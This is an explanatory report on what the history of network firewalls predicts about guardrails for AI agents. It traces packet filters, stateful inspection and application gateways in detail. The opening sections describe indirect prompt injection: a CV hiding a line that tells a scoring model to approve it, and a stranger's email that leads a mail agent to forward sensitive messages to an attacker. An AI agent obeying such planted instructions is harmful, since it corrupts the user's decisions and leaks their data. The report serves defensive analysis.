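# What the evolution of network firewalls predicts about AI agent guardrails

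## What is being compared, and when can the history of one predict the other?

A network firewall is one or more machines placed between two computer networks to let some traffic through and block the rest. Engineers built the first ones in the late 1980s. An AI agent, a much newer invention, is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command shell. Companies that deploy agents now surround them with controls called guardrails. Their designers often borrow the firewall's vocabulary and, with it, the expectation that guardrails will develop as firewalls did. Whether that expectation is sound depends on how both systems work.

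### Packets, ports and connections

Computers on the internet exchange data in packets, small blocks that travel separately. Each packet has a header, which contains the sender's address, the destination address and some control information, and a payload, which is the content being sent. Since one machine runs many programs at once, the header also includes port numbers, which identify the program that should receive the packet. Web servers usually listen on port 80 or 443, and mail servers on port 25.

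A protocol is an agreed set of rules for the format and order of messages. Protocols are arranged in layers. The Internet Protocol (IP) gets a packet to the right machine. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a layer above, turns separate packets into a reliable two-way conversation, called a connection. Application protocols such as HTTP for web pages and SMTP for mail run on top of TCP. In the packet headers, the SYN flag opens a connection, ACK acknowledges what has arrived, and FIN closes the connection. However, a sender can set the ACK flag on a packet that belongs to no connection.

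*Network Firewalls*, a survey by Ingham and Forrest, defines a firewall by three conditions: it stands at the boundary between two networks, all traffic between them must pass through it, and it allows or blocks traffic according to rules that make up its policy. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a filter that people can bypass enforces very little. In a passage from their 1994 book on firewalls, reproduced by Elon University, William Cheswick and Steven Bellovin had also required the firewall to be immune to penetration. Ingham and Forrest list resistance to compromise as desirable but not required, which is probably right.

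The boundary also marks what an organisation trusts. The organisation assumes that people and software inside the boundary are not malicious, but doesn't assume this about those outside. Traffic crosses the boundary in both directions, and some early firewalls existed mainly to stop data from leaving.

### Agents, tool calls and guardrails

The developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and illustrates the loop with a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, collects the request, the user's stored preferences and descriptions of the available tools into a list of messages and passes the list to the model. If the model's output contains a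 tool call, a structured request to run a tool with given arguments (such as the weather service with a city and a date range), the runtime runs the tool and appends the result to the list. The model then produces the next step from the longer list, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a limit on steps.

The model only writes a request to open a file or send a message, and the runtime carries it out. A control can therefore intervene between the request and the action. The list of messages matters just as much, because it contains both the user's instruction and a web page written by a stranger, and the model processes both as text.

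This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to try to redirect it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Nothing inside the model marks the CV as data and the recruiter's request as an instruction; the model just predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it is given. In a scoring system the damage is a bad score, but an agent can act on what it reads. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a stranger's email that leads a mail agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

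In this report, a guardrail is any control outside the agent's model that inspects, limits or blocks what the agent reads or does while it runs. This definition excludes training the model to resist manipulation. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes the same distinction between security trained into a model and guardrails built around it. Some guardrails check text on its way into or out of the model. Others check the actions an agent requests before they are carried out. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the user's machine. A third kind restricts which files and network destinations the agent's tools can reach from the machine where they run.

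The demanding condition that firewalls must meet also applies to guardrails at each of these places. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) adopts it almost unchanged from earlier network research, stating that a guardrail cannot reliably enforce anything if an agent can bypass it.

### Is it the same problem again?

Some people in the security trade see similarities between AI security and the network security of the 1990s. Truesdell (2025), in *To See AI Security’s Future, Look to Network Security’s Past*, compares a prompt to a packet's payload, and a prompt filter to an intrusion detection system, which scans traffic for signs of attack. Attackers also split attacks into harmless-looking pieces on networks before they did so against AI systems. Truesdell was writing for Pangea, a vendor with an interest in the subject, and the essay is better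 at finding resemblances than at examining why network defences developed as they did. Truesdell also concedes an important difference, which is that firewall rules and network segmentation could once determine who had access to what, but are less relevant for AI applications, where permissions have to travel with the data.

Tran and colleagues make the case more carefully. They argue that network researchers have already built the necessary mechanisms, "only for a different entity", but accept that fixed rules will not be enough. A rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from telling an approved one too much, such as giving a restaurant-booking service medical details that belong in a health application.

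David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, takes the opposite view in SC Media's *AI agents have broken the security perimeter*. A support agent may read a customer's ticket, search internal documents, pull an account record and issue a refund, and most of the systems involved cannot be routed through a classic firewall or proxy. A firewall also could not determine whether the agent should have combined two pieces of customer data. Mytton has a product to sell too, but his objection is sound against anyone who pictures a single device at the edge of the network.

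The lack of a perimeter that encloses the work is weaker as an objection to using the history, because firewalls had the same problem long before agents existed. Steven Bellovin's *Distributed Firewalls* (1999) described the conventional firewall as relying on controlled entry points and on trust in everyone inside, and reported that the growth of internet connections had already called that trust into question.

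A more troubling difference appears in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the analogy to design controls for agents that negotiate with other agents, for instance to book a trip. The other side's attacks resemble ordinary business messages, much as malicious email resembled ordinary email. But the other side also converses with the agent the firewall protects and can adjust its approach after every reply, which is harder to find a precedent for.

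Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes a middle position. Its *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, accepts that agents may be a new category of software but points out that they still read files, open sockets (a program's end of a network connection) and start processes. Operating systems have had controls over all of these for decades. In Anthropic's deployments, the established isolation tools held, and the flaws were in components the company had built around them. This evidence comes from one company describing its own products, though it includes failures the company had no commercial reason to publicize. It also covers only how agents use system resources, which they do in the same way as older software. Unlike older software, agents may also follow instructions they find in the text of a file.

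Agents have also been compared with things other than networks. Pirch and colleagues compare the agent with an operating system, in which the model corresponds to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent with a customer service worker whom callers try to deceive, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. Each comparison is partly apt, which is a reason not to settle a question using only one of them.

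### A test for the analogy

A pattern in the history of firewalls gives reason to expect the same pattern in agent guardrails only if whatever caused it is also present in agents. Applying this test means finding that cause, then looking for it in how agents work and how people use them.

Two defences can both be called firewalls and still have different weaknesses, so the name alone is no basis for predicting how either will fare. OpenAI uses the phrase "AI firewalling" for an intermediary that tries to sort incoming text into malicious and harmless, and finds that fully developed attacks usually get past it. Abdelnabi and colleagues use "firewall" for a system that converts another agent's message into a fixed set of fields, such as a price per night or a star rating, and checks each against permitted values. This system can block manipulative prose without recognising it, because none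 of the fields accepts prose, whereas OpenAI's intermediary has to recognise manipulation to stop it.

David C's post applies the same test to a related problem, SQL injection, and only one of two predictions passes. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database strictly as data. This works because a database engine treats data and commands differently. A language model does not, so the cure doesn't carry over to prompt injection despite the shared name. The post does expect the pattern of adoption and breaches to repeat. Websites came to depend on SQL before most of them had dealt with the weakness, and a decade of breaches followed. Developers are now building language models into most applications in much the same order.

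One easy case for predicting agent guardrails from firewalls starts with what Ingham and Forrest call the "permeable membrane". A firewall has to let some traffic through, since an owner who wanted none could unplug the cable, and whatever it lets through can carry an attack. Organisations needed email, so their firewalls admitted it, and worms such as "I Love You" and Sobig arrived that way. This happened because the protected system has to accept outside material to be useful. The same is fully true of agents, since a research agent, for example, needs to read web pages written by strangers. Attackers are therefore likely to concentrate on content that the agent has permission to read. Anthropic describes exactly this exposure, in which an approved connection to the code-hosting site GitHub passes its malware checks and still delivers a document with planted instructions.

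The history of network address translation is just as clearly a poor predictor for agents. The internet ran short of addresses, so people put many machines behind a router that shared a single address among them. The router keeps a table of the connections that inside machines have started, and an outsider cannot reach a machine for which the table has no entry. As Ingham and Forrest note, this gives protection similar to a proxy's. Households and offices that only wanted to share an address got a barrier as well. Agents' owners face no comparable shortage that would push them to isolate their agents. Some other convenience may yet give agents a default defence, but this history gives no reason to expect it.

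The test has obvious weaknesses. Firewalls developed once, on one internet, and much of the testimony about why they developed as they did comes from people who built or sold them. A cause that shaped firewalls can also be present in agents but be outweighed by a stronger one. A prediction that passes the test is worth considering, but how much confidence it deserves depends on how well the historical record supports the cause and how closely the agent case matches the firewall case.

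### The trouble with generations

Firewall designs did not form a neat sequence in which each replaced a cruder one, so the makers of agent guardrails cannot predict what comes next by finding their place in it. Popular accounts of firewall history suggest such a sequence and make prediction look easier than it is. Palo Alto Networks' *The History of Firewalls*, a vendor's timeline, assigns packet filters, which allow or block each packet based only on its header, to a first generation in the 1990s and starts a second in the early 2000s.

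The products did not appear in that order. According to Avolio, in *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years*, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) delivered the first commercial firewall in June 1991, and the resulting product, DEC SEAL, already combined packet filtering with application gateways. These gateways are programs that end a connection at the firewall, check the application's own protocol and open a second connection onward. Check Point's Firewall-1 brought stateful inspection (packet filtering with a memory of open connections) to the market in 1994. Buyers were still choosing between the approaches years later. According to a notice on LinuxSecurity, a 1998 paper was meant to clear up their confusion about packet filters and application gateways.

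The inventors were not following a single line of development either. In Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* (2008), Avolio remembers that the teams at DEC and AT&T built different technology for different problems, and that AT&T's main concern was that nothing should get out. In the same article, Nir Zuk, who helped build Check Point's firewall, dismisses everyone else's work as academic, and Marcus Ranum, who wrote DEC's proxies, calls his own reputation as the inventor "marketing BS".

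Rival firewall designs were on sale at the same time, so we need to explain why buyers preferred one to another. Their reasons may have had little to do with security. Avolio credits Firewall-1 with bringing icons, colours and a mouse to administrators who had been editing text files.

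## Why did packet filters begin to remember connections?

The first firewalls were routers, the machines that pass packets from one network to the next. Organisations already owned routers when they began to worry about intruders, and this shaped what early filters could do.

### Filtering at the router

The early internet served a small community that valued openness. Darmohray, in *firewalls and fairy tales*, recalls that guest accounts were customary and that professional meetings dealt with reliability and easier administration. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the network. Darmohray dates the end of "blind trust" to the worm and describes administrators improvising access controls afterwards.

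The worm probably sped up this change more than it caused it. Farrow's *Bill Cheswick on Firewalls* reports that Cheswick was working with a firewall at Bell Labs as early as 1987. Ingham and Forrest argue that growth would soon have ended the trusting community anyway. They also list other break-ins from the same years, including one by German spies whom Clifford Stoll found tampering with his system.

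*Simple and Flexible Datagram Access Controls for Unix-based Gateways* (Mogul, 1989) is usually credited with starting packet filtering for security. It came out four months after the worm, but its introduction doesn't mention the worm. Mogul, a researcher at DEC, started from the fact that organisations were connecting their networks to one another. Each connection exposed every inside machine to every outsider, and nobody could secure "tens of thousands of poorly-managed workstations" one at a time. He wrote a program called screend for Unix machines that served as routers. Before forwarding each packet, the kernel passed its headers to screend, which compared them with rules in a text file. The kernel then forwarded or dropped the packet based on the result.

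The filter was fast enough to use. A packet took about 4 milliseconds to cross Mogul's test network without filtering. The program added 1 millisecond when it could reuse a recent decision, and 4.5 milliseconds when it had to search a hundred rules. Mogul notes that commercial routers could already screen packets by address, and that Cisco's could also screen them by port number.

Filtering was also nearly free. *Firewall Gateways* (1994), a chapter of Cheswick and Bellovin's book, points out that an organisation already needed a router to reach the internet, and the router's software included filtering. Users did not have to change their programs or habits, which helped because many of them resented the idea. Darmohray compares giving a talk on network security in those days to volunteering for the dunking booth at a carnival.

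These filters judged each packet on its own. This followed an internet design principle, which Mogul cites, that routers need not keep a history of the packets they forward.

### Five rules for email

In 1992 Chapman, in *Network (In)Security Through IP Packet Filtering*, showed what could go wrong with a company that wants to exchange email with the outside world and nothing else. Many routers of the time could check a packet's destination port but not its source port. On such a router the company needs five rules:

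| Rule | Direction | From | To | Destination port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | outside | inside | 25 | permit |
| B | out | inside | outside | 1024 or higher | permit |
| C | out | inside | outside | 25 | permit |
| D | in | outside | inside | 1024 or higher | permit |
| E | either | any | any | any | deny |

Rules A and B are for incoming mail, and C and D are for outgoing mail. Each direction needs two rules because TCP packets flow both ways, even when all the data goes one way. The rules include high port numbers because, by Unix convention, a program that contacts a mail server on port 25 uses a temporary port on its own machine, normally numbered 1024 or above. The server's replies go to that port.

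Suppose an inside machine sends mail from its port 3000 to port 25 on an outside server. Rule C permits the packet, and rule D permits the server's reply to port 3000. Rule D has to cover all the high ports because the administrator cannot know which one the machine will use. If an outsider tries to connect to Telnet, a remote-login service on port 23, none of the first four rules applies and rule E drops the packet.

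Suppose an outsider opens a connection from port 5000 to port 6000 on an inside machine. The X Window System, which draws a Unix user's screen, listens on port 6000, and an intruder who reaches it may be able to copy the screen and record keystrokes. Rule D permits the packet and rule B permits the reply. Each pair of rules does what the administrator intended, but B and D together allow any connection between two high ports.

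Checking the source port as well closes part of this gap. Rule D can then require incoming packets to come from port 25, which excludes the packet from port 5000. However, the outsider controls the outside machine, so they can send from port 25 instead.

The next refinement uses the ACK flag, which is absent from the packet that opens a TCP connection but present in almost every later one. If rule D also requires ACK, outsiders can continue a connection but can't start one. Cisco's routers already offered such a rule for "established" connections.

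But any sender can set the flag, so a packet sent from port 25 with ACK set satisfies rule D even if no inside machine ever opened a connection. Cheswick and Bellovin knew this and relied on the receiving machine to reject a packet for a connection it had not started, which they called a fair assumption "to date". The assumption did not hold up well. Ingham and Forrest describe attacks that got through filters this way and exploited bugs in machines' networking software, and mapping tools that could chart an inside network as if the firewall did not exist.

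### Traffic that did not fit

The ACK flag exists only in TCP. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which machines use for quick exchanges such as looking up a name in the internet's directory, sends independent messages, with no connections. *Firewall Gateways* gives the example of an inside machine that queries a service on port 7 of an outside machine. The reply travels from port 7 to whichever high port the inside machine used. A UDP packet from port 7 to port 2049 is probably an attack on a file server, but 2049 is also a high port, so a filter that keeps no record of the query cannot tell the attack from a reply. Cheswick and Bellovin therefore advised banning almost all outgoing UDP, even though the requests themselves were harmless.

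The file transfer protocol, FTP, caused a different problem because it uses two connections. The user's program opens the first, to port 21 on the server, and uses it to send commands. To transfer a file, the program chooses one of its own ports and sends the number in a PORT command, and the server opens a second connection to that port. Normal use of this popular service therefore requires an outsider to open a connection to an unpredictable high port, which the ACK rule is meant to prevent. FTP also had a mode in which the user's program opens both connections, but in 1994 using it meant installing modified programs on every inside machine, and some servers did not understand the command for this mode.

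Forged addresses were a problem for any filter that relied on headers, since a sender can write any source address. A router can catch an outside packet with an inside source address by checking which wire the packet came in on. But screend didn't check this, and some routers filtered packets only on the way out, after discarding that information. Checking the wire also doesn't help if the forged address belongs to another outside machine.

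Fragmented packets were another problem. A router may split a packet that is too large for the next link, and only the first fragment contains the port numbers. Some filters checked the first fragment and let the others through, because the destination cannot rebuild a packet without its beginning. Mogul saw that two cooperating machines could still smuggle data out in fake fragments, and that an attacker could fill a victim's memory with fragments whose first piece never arrived. RFC 1858, a 1995 note in the internet's standards series, added that an attacker could arrange fragments so that the filter and the destination read different headers.

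Because the Internet Protocol allows packets to be split into fragments, Mogul made screend keep a table of recent first fragments. The program treated later fragments of a packet the same way as the first, and dropped them if it had not seen the first. Entries lasted a few seconds at most. This was four years before Check Point's patent application.

Chapman came close to naming what most of these problems had in common, observing that administrators think in terms of connections while filters deal with the packets that make them up. Ingham and Forrest credit Chapman as one of the first to point out the problem with stateless filters, which keep no record of connections. That credit is fair for the diagnosis, but Chapman mostly proposed improving stateless filters by having them check source ports and incoming packets, making their rules more readable and providing tools to test them. Chapman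 wrote only that addressing the mismatch between connections and packets "might also prove valuable". According to Darmohray, one router maker, Livingston Enterprises, built the features Chapman had asked for.

### The state table

A stateful firewall records open connections in a state table. Each entry holds the two addresses, the two port numbers, the protocol, the connection's current stage and the time of its last packet.

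When a packet arrives, the firewall looks for a matching entry. If it finds one and the packet fits the connection's current stage, the firewall forwards the packet and restarts the entry's timer. If it finds none, it checks its rules, and for TCP it accepts only a packet that opens a connection. If a rule permits the packet, the firewall forwards it and creates an entry. It deletes the entry after both sides have closed the connection with FIN packets, or after a set period without traffic, called the timeout.

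The company in Chapman's example no longer needs rules B and D. It only has to state who may open a connection, which is outsiders to port 25 inside and insiders to port 25 outside. The state table takes care of the replies. Running the earlier packets through each version of the filter gives these results:

| Packet arriving from outside | Destination port only | With source port | With ACK rule | With state table |
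|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a mail delivery, port 4000 to 25 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Answers mail from inside, port 25 to 3000 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Opens a connection, port 5000 to 6000 | pass | drop | drop | drop |
| Opens a connection, port 25 to 6000 | pass | pass | drop | drop |
| Has ACK set but no connection, port 25 to 6000 | pass | pass | pass | drop |

UDP has no connections, so the firewall creates an entry when a query goes out and treats a packet that comes back from the same address and port within a short time as the reply. For FTP, the firewall reads the commands on the first connection, finds the port number in the PORT command, and adds an entry for the second connection before the server opens it.

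Gil Shwed, a founder of the Israeli start-up Check Point, filed a patent application on 15 December 1993 that the company's own history presents as the birth of stateful inspection. The patent, *System for securing inbound and outbound data packet flow*, is mostly about letting an administrator enter rules on a graphical screen and translating them into instructions for a general-purpose filter. The record of earlier packets is a fairly small part of it, and the instructions for writing to tables and looking things up in them are among the optional additions. The patent does provide for a timeout on "connectionless" sessions, and one version of the invention uses stored results. In a follow-on patent, *System for securing the flow of and selectively modifying packets*, Shwed, Kramer and colleagues (1998) state more plainly that the results come "from previous inspections".

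Other people had similar ideas. In December 1994, the year FireWall-1 was released, an administrator asked on a mailing list for the NetBSD operating system whether anyone had built a gateway that would open access to an inside machine when that machine contacted the outside, and close it again after a timeout. The message, *Packet Screening/Firewall Stuff Available/Recommended?* (1994), mentions screend as a partial solution. The proposal was cruder than a state table because it would have exposed the whole machine instead of one connection. According to Ingham and Forrest, the first peer-reviewed paper on adding state to a packet filter appeared in 1998.

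### What the memory cost

A state table takes up memory, and outsiders can influence how much. If new entries arrive at a rate of *r* per second and each lasts *T* seconds, the table holds about *r* × *T* entries. With a thousand new connections a second and a one-minute timeout, it holds about 60,000 entries. An attacker who opens permitted connections and then goes silent makes each entry last for the full timeout. Once the table is full, the firewall must refuse new connections or drop existing ones. A shorter timeout frees memory sooner but cuts off legitimate users whose connections have gone quiet.

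Mogul had run into this with screend's fragment table in 1989. The table's size and the lifetime of its entries had to suit the rate at which fragments arrived. Mogul called this "a difficult problem" and said it might make it impractical to run protocols that fragment heavily through screend. The table also worked only if every fragment of a packet went through the same router. Connection tables have a similar limitation, because a firewall cannot track a connection if it receives only half of the traffic. Tracking connections is also hard to divide between processors. According to Check Point, its firewalls used a single processor core to inspect traffic and maintain the state table until 2009.

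The code that follows FTP has a subtler weakness. A plain packet filter reads a few header fields in fixed positions, but to find a PORT command, the firewall must interpret text written by one of the two parties and then open a port based on it. If the firewall misreads the text, or someone influences what it contains, the firewall opens the wrong port. Each protocol that negotiates ports in its own way needs its own helper code, which can have its own bugs.

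A stateful firewall has to invent connections for UDP, and it cannot confirm that a UDP packet is a reply, so a forged packet with the right addresses and ports will pass if it arrives in time. *Application Gateways and Stateful Inspection*, a critique on Avolio's website, calls this "the illusion of security where no security exists". That is too harsh, because the state table entry admits packets only from one outside address and port to one inside port, for a short time, whereas a stateless filter that allows UDP replies leaves all the high ports open permanently. The critique is right, though, that a state table does not check the content of the traffic.

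### Attacks or awkward protocols?

Attacks explain why organisations wanted packet filters, but users' demand for services better explains why the filters began to remember connections. A site that cared only about keeping intruders out could already block UDP, incoming FTP connections and the X Window System, which is more or less what Cheswick and Bellovin recommended, but its users then lost services they wanted. With a state table, the site could allow many of those services without leaving the high ports open. Avolio describes the same pressure more generally, with firewalls barely keeping up with new applications that immediately became a "requirement".

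The timing supports this reading. The false ACK packet is the only case in the table above that requires a state table to stop, and in 1994, after Check Point had filed its patent, two of the leading experts still thought the receiving machines could handle it. In the patent, Shwed mentions future threats in passing but complains mainly that existing filters cannot accommodate new protocols, cost too much to adapt and need to be transparent to users. An inventor has commercial reasons to stress flexibility, so the patent does not settle the question by itself. But screend's fragment table and the NetBSD administrator's request, neither of which came from someone with a patent to sell, also support this reading.

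Speed is a weaker explanation. According to Check Point's history, one problem with older filters was that they repeated the same decision for every packet of a connection. But screend avoided most of that repetition in 1989 by storing recent decisions, without tracking connections.

Packet filters began to remember connections because the right decision about a packet depended on earlier packets, and the packet's headers were poor evidence of what those had been. AI agents present the same problem. Whether an agent should send an email can depend on what its user asked for and what it has read since, and the tool call shows little of either. Developers of guardrails that judge each tool call alone are therefore likely to face pressure to keep a record of earlier steps. How well such a record will work is much less certain. A firewall can match a reply to its request exactly by comparing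 addresses, ports and protocol, but no comparable set of fields ties a tool call to what the user wanted.

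## Why did application gateways lose ground although they saw more?

A state table shows whether a packet belongs to a permitted connection, but not whether that connection is carrying a memo or an attack on the mail server. Application gateways could examine what a connection was being used for, but buyers came to prefer Check Point's stateful filter, even though it went on sale about three years later.

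### What a gateway does with a message

With an application gateway, or proxy, an outside mail server sends its message to a program on the firewall, and the firewall then opens a second connection to a machine inside. No packet passes directly between the two sides, so a packet with a forged ACK flag gets no further than the firewall.

*A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* (Ranum and Avolio, 1994) describes smap, a mail proxy from the security company Trusted Information Systems (TIS). Most Unix machines received mail with sendmail, a program with about 20,000 lines of code that ran with special privileges. The Morris worm had broken into machines through it. Smap had 700 lines, few enough for someone to check them all.

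To deliver mail, the sending server identifies itself with HELO, names the sender with FROM and the recipient with RCPT, transmits the text after DATA, and finishes with QUIT. Smap carried out only those five commands. If an outsider sent VRFY, which checks whether a given user exists, smap returned an error. Smap was confined to one directory, where it saved each message. A separate program then passed the saved messages to sendmail, so outsiders never exchanged commands with sendmail directly.

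An application gateway could allow one file-transfer command and block another. An FTP user sends RETR to download a file and STOR to upload one, both over the same connection to port 21, so a rule about ports permits both or neither. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) describes a gateway at DEC that blocked STOR, which let employees fetch files but not send any out. A sample configuration for the TIS software let users on one network download freely but made them prove their identity before uploading. In 1992, DEC was testing a way to do this in which the gateway displayed a random number, the user encrypted it with a hand-held calculator, and the gateway checked the answer.

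Smap did not check whether a message's contents were harmful. Ranum and Avolio acknowledged that mail could still carry an attack on a program inside the network, and they expected that trying to recognise such messages would draw administrators into an arms race.

### From DEC to the White House

Employees had accounts on DEC's original gateway and logged in to it to run FTP. Ranum ran a similar machine for a sales support unit but didn't want to hand out accounts, partly because users choose passwords that are easy to guess. According to Ranum and Avolio's *fwtk history*, he wrote an FTP proxy over a Christmas break and gave people access through that instead. A salesman then sold a copy of the system to a very large customer, so DEC needed a manual and a name for it, and chose SEAL. Avolio dates the product to 1991, while Dark Reading dates it to 1992.

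Koblas and Koblas (1992) presented a different kind of proxy, SOCKS, which could relay any TCP connection, whatever the application. Darmohray reports that it became publicly available the same year. Lee, who extended the program, explains in *SOCKS* that it can check permission when a session begins and then just passes the data along. One program therefore served every TCP application, but it examined no more of the content than a packet filter did.

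Ranum and Avolio both moved to TIS. About a month after Ranum arrived, the US Defense Department's research agency called to ask whether the company knew anything about firewalls, because the White House was going online. Avolio and Ranum (1994) set out the policy for the resulting system, including the rule that security takes priority over service when the two cannot be reconciled. On 1 October 1993, TIS released the project's proxies and their source code as the free Firewall Toolkit. Darmohray dates the White House job to 1994, which must be too late if the toolkit came out of it. Ranum then packaged the software on an Intel computer as Gauntlet, the company's commercial firewall.

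Check Point introduced FireWall-1 in the second quarter of 1994, according to its annual report for 1997 (*Form 20-F/A*). By then organisations could already buy a gateway from DEC or download one from TIS.

### One proxy for each protocol

A gateway can check an application's commands only if someone has written a program to interpret them. The 1994 toolkit supported mail, file transfer, Telnet and Usenet news. Ranum and Avolio listed the World Wide Web among the services they still had to add. The toolkit relayed no UDP traffic, although the firewall machine could look up names and set clocks for the machines inside.

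New applications then arrived quickly, among them internet audio, video conferencing and remote access to databases. In its annual report, Check Point advertised more than 120 predefined applications and argued that gateways "lack the extensibility" to keep up. Check Point had an interest in saying so, but its main rival, TIS, conceded much of the point. In *Application Gateways and Stateful Inspection*, a 1998 paper for TIS, Avolio and Blask wrote that the real measure of a gateway vendor was how quickly it could produce proxies for new applications.

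Avolio and Blask also quoted Check Point's instructions for supporting NetMeeting, Microsoft's conferencing program, which consisted of adding TCP port 1503. To them, this showed that the filter had no logic specific to NetMeeting, whereas Gauntlet's proxy could control which users had access. They were right about the difference in security. But an administrator whose colleagues wanted to hold a meeting could follow Check Point's instructions in a minute, and could do the same for a program that no vendor had yet studied.

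Avolio and Blask imagined a fashionable new application called "Cool Format" that turns out to let strangers erase employees' disks. A gateway blocks it until someone finds out what it does. This is a fair argument for gateways, but it also explains why they were unpopular, because a gateway blocks harmless new applications for just as long.

Brazil recalls in *A Practical History of the Firewall* how this affected sales. He worked with firewalls in the 1990s and now runs FireMon, a firewall management company. In nearly every customer trial, he writes, the firewall mishandled some of the customer's traffic. The installer of a stateful filter could often fix the problem by defining a new service, while the installer of a proxy had to ask the vendor for help or find an awkward workaround. This is one practitioner's memory, which he admits is imperfect, but it fits what both vendors wrote at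 the time.

Gateway vendors tried to keep up by offering generic proxies, which relay traffic without inspecting its contents. The TIS toolkit already had one, plug-gw. *RE: GXD vs. SPF* (Stout, 1998) quotes a mailing-list message in which Avolio accepted that a stateful filter could do the same job just as securely and faster. A generic proxy let a gateway support a new service immediately, but it gave up the inspection that justified having a gateway.

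Proxies also required changes to users' software or habits. SOCKS was invisible once it was running, but it needed modified software on every computer, and only the vendor could modify some commercial programs. The TIS toolkit worked with users' existing software but required extra steps. For example, to reach an outside machine by Telnet, a user first connected to the firewall and then typed a second command naming the destination. Avolio and Ranum warned in 1994 that people bypass cumbersome security to get their work done.

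Mail was an exception because messages already travelled from server to server, so a mail proxy added one more stop and users had nothing new to learn. Ranum and Avolio noted how well mail suited proxies. The contrast suggests that buyers objected to proxies only when they interrupted work.

### How much did speed matter?

A proxy does more work than a filter because each packet has to pass through the firewall's complete networking software twice, as Ingham and Forrest explain. Brazil recalls that speed was a primary buying criterion and that proxies were significantly slower.

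For an ordinary office in the mid-1990s, speed was probably a weak reason to avoid a gateway. A typical fast internet connection was a T-1 line, which carried 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps), and Ranum and Avolio found that the line, rather than the gateway, was usually the bottleneck. By 1998 Avolio and Blask were advising customers to consider packet filters for speed only above 75 to 100 Mbps. AT&T's second gateway became overloaded, but in *How to Build an Application-Level Gateway* Cheswick and Bellovin attribute this mainly to the private network link between its inner and outer machines.

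The speed difference mattered more as networks became faster. In a test from about 2003, the trade magazine Network Computing measured FireWall-1 at 766 Mbps as a stateful filter and 122 Mbps with its web proxy switched on. Buyers in the 1990s may also have bought extra speed for growth they expected. Speed is also easier to sell than the quality of inspection because it is much easier to compare.

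Distribution is a rival explanation for Check Point's success. Sun Microsystems sold FireWall-1 under its own brand, and its software subsidiary accounted for 64% of Check Point's revenue in 1995, though only 19% by 1997. FireWall-1's graphical interface probably helped too. A gateway with the same interface and sales force might have done better. The evidence cannot cleanly separate these causes, but gateway makers later spent much of their effort making gateways faster and less visible, which suggests that customers had objected to more than the interface.

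Filters also overtook application gateways more slowly than the sales figures suggest. Tech Monitor reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that Check Point led the market in 1996/97 with 23% of sales. Yet in January 1998 Avolio and Blask said that most firewalls in use were application gateways, and that most of those ran TIS software. Both could be true, because TIS's toolkit was free and free copies don't appear in revenue. Check Point (2002) later cited an IDC figure that gave it 65% of the 2001 market for enterprise firewall and VPN software, a category that excludes some kinds of firewall.

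### The two designs merge

Transparent proxies removed the need for users to install special software or type a second command. The user's program addresses its packets to the real destination, as if there were no firewall. The firewall intercepts them, makes its own connection to that destination, and answers the program as though it were the remote machine. The firewall can still check the application's commands. Gauntlet adopted this design.

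Researchers also developed a technique called splicing, which slowed traffic less. A proxy examines the start of a conversation, and once it approves, the firewall handles the remaining packets as a packet filter would. In October 1998 Network Associates, which had merged with TIS that February, released a version of Gauntlet with a technology it called Adaptive Proxy. *New Gauntlet Firewall Has 10x Performance Improvement* (Andrews, 1998) reports the company's claim of a tenfold gain in speed with no loss of security.

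Check Point started with a filter and moved toward the same compromise. Its annual report for 1997 describes an interface that let other companies' virus scanners and web filters plug into FireWall-1, and Avolio and Blask noted with some satisfaction that Check Point had added proxies too. Network Computing doubted that many of its readers knew about the proxies. An administrator could turn on a proxy's stricter inspection for some rules and leave the rest to the faster filter.

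Meanwhile the web was weakening the strongest objection to gateways, which was that each protocol needed its own program. Ingham and Forrest observe that developers built many new protocols on top of HTTP because firewalls usually let it through. As a result, it became harder to tell from a port number which application was running. One web proxy could also handle traffic that once would have needed many programs, although it still had to interpret each application's use of HTTP. W3C's *Why An Application Level Proxy?* lists other benefits that web proxies offered users, including caching (keeping copies of pages), detailed logs and the ability to restrict particular requests.

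Then a series of worms showed how much harm permitted traffic could do. ILOVEYOU (2000) and Sobig (2003) arrived as email, while Code Red and Nimda (both 2001) attacked Microsoft's web server software, though Nimda also spread in other ways. A stateful filter in front of a public web server has to let strangers connect to port 80, and it can't tell an attack on that port from an ordinary visit. A web proxy can examine the request itself. The one in FireWall-1 could reject web addresses and headers that were too long or contained unexpected characters, which are common signs of an attempt to overflow a server's memory.

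These attacks made many more organisations want content inspection in their firewalls, although Check Point was already offering virus scanning three years before ILOVEYOU. Ingham and Forrest attribute the demand for mail scanning at the firewall to email attacks, but point out that scanners that rely on known signatures miss new attacks.

Vendors sold the resulting combinations under several names. A web application firewall, usually a proxy, sits in front of an organisation's own web servers and checks the requests they receive. Unified threat management combines a packet filter, virus scanning, web filtering and intrusion prevention in one device. A next-generation firewall tries to identify the application from the traffic itself, regardless of port, and applies rules to applications and users. In 2005 Darmohray described products sold as "deep inspection" as just packet filters that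 looked a little further into the packet.

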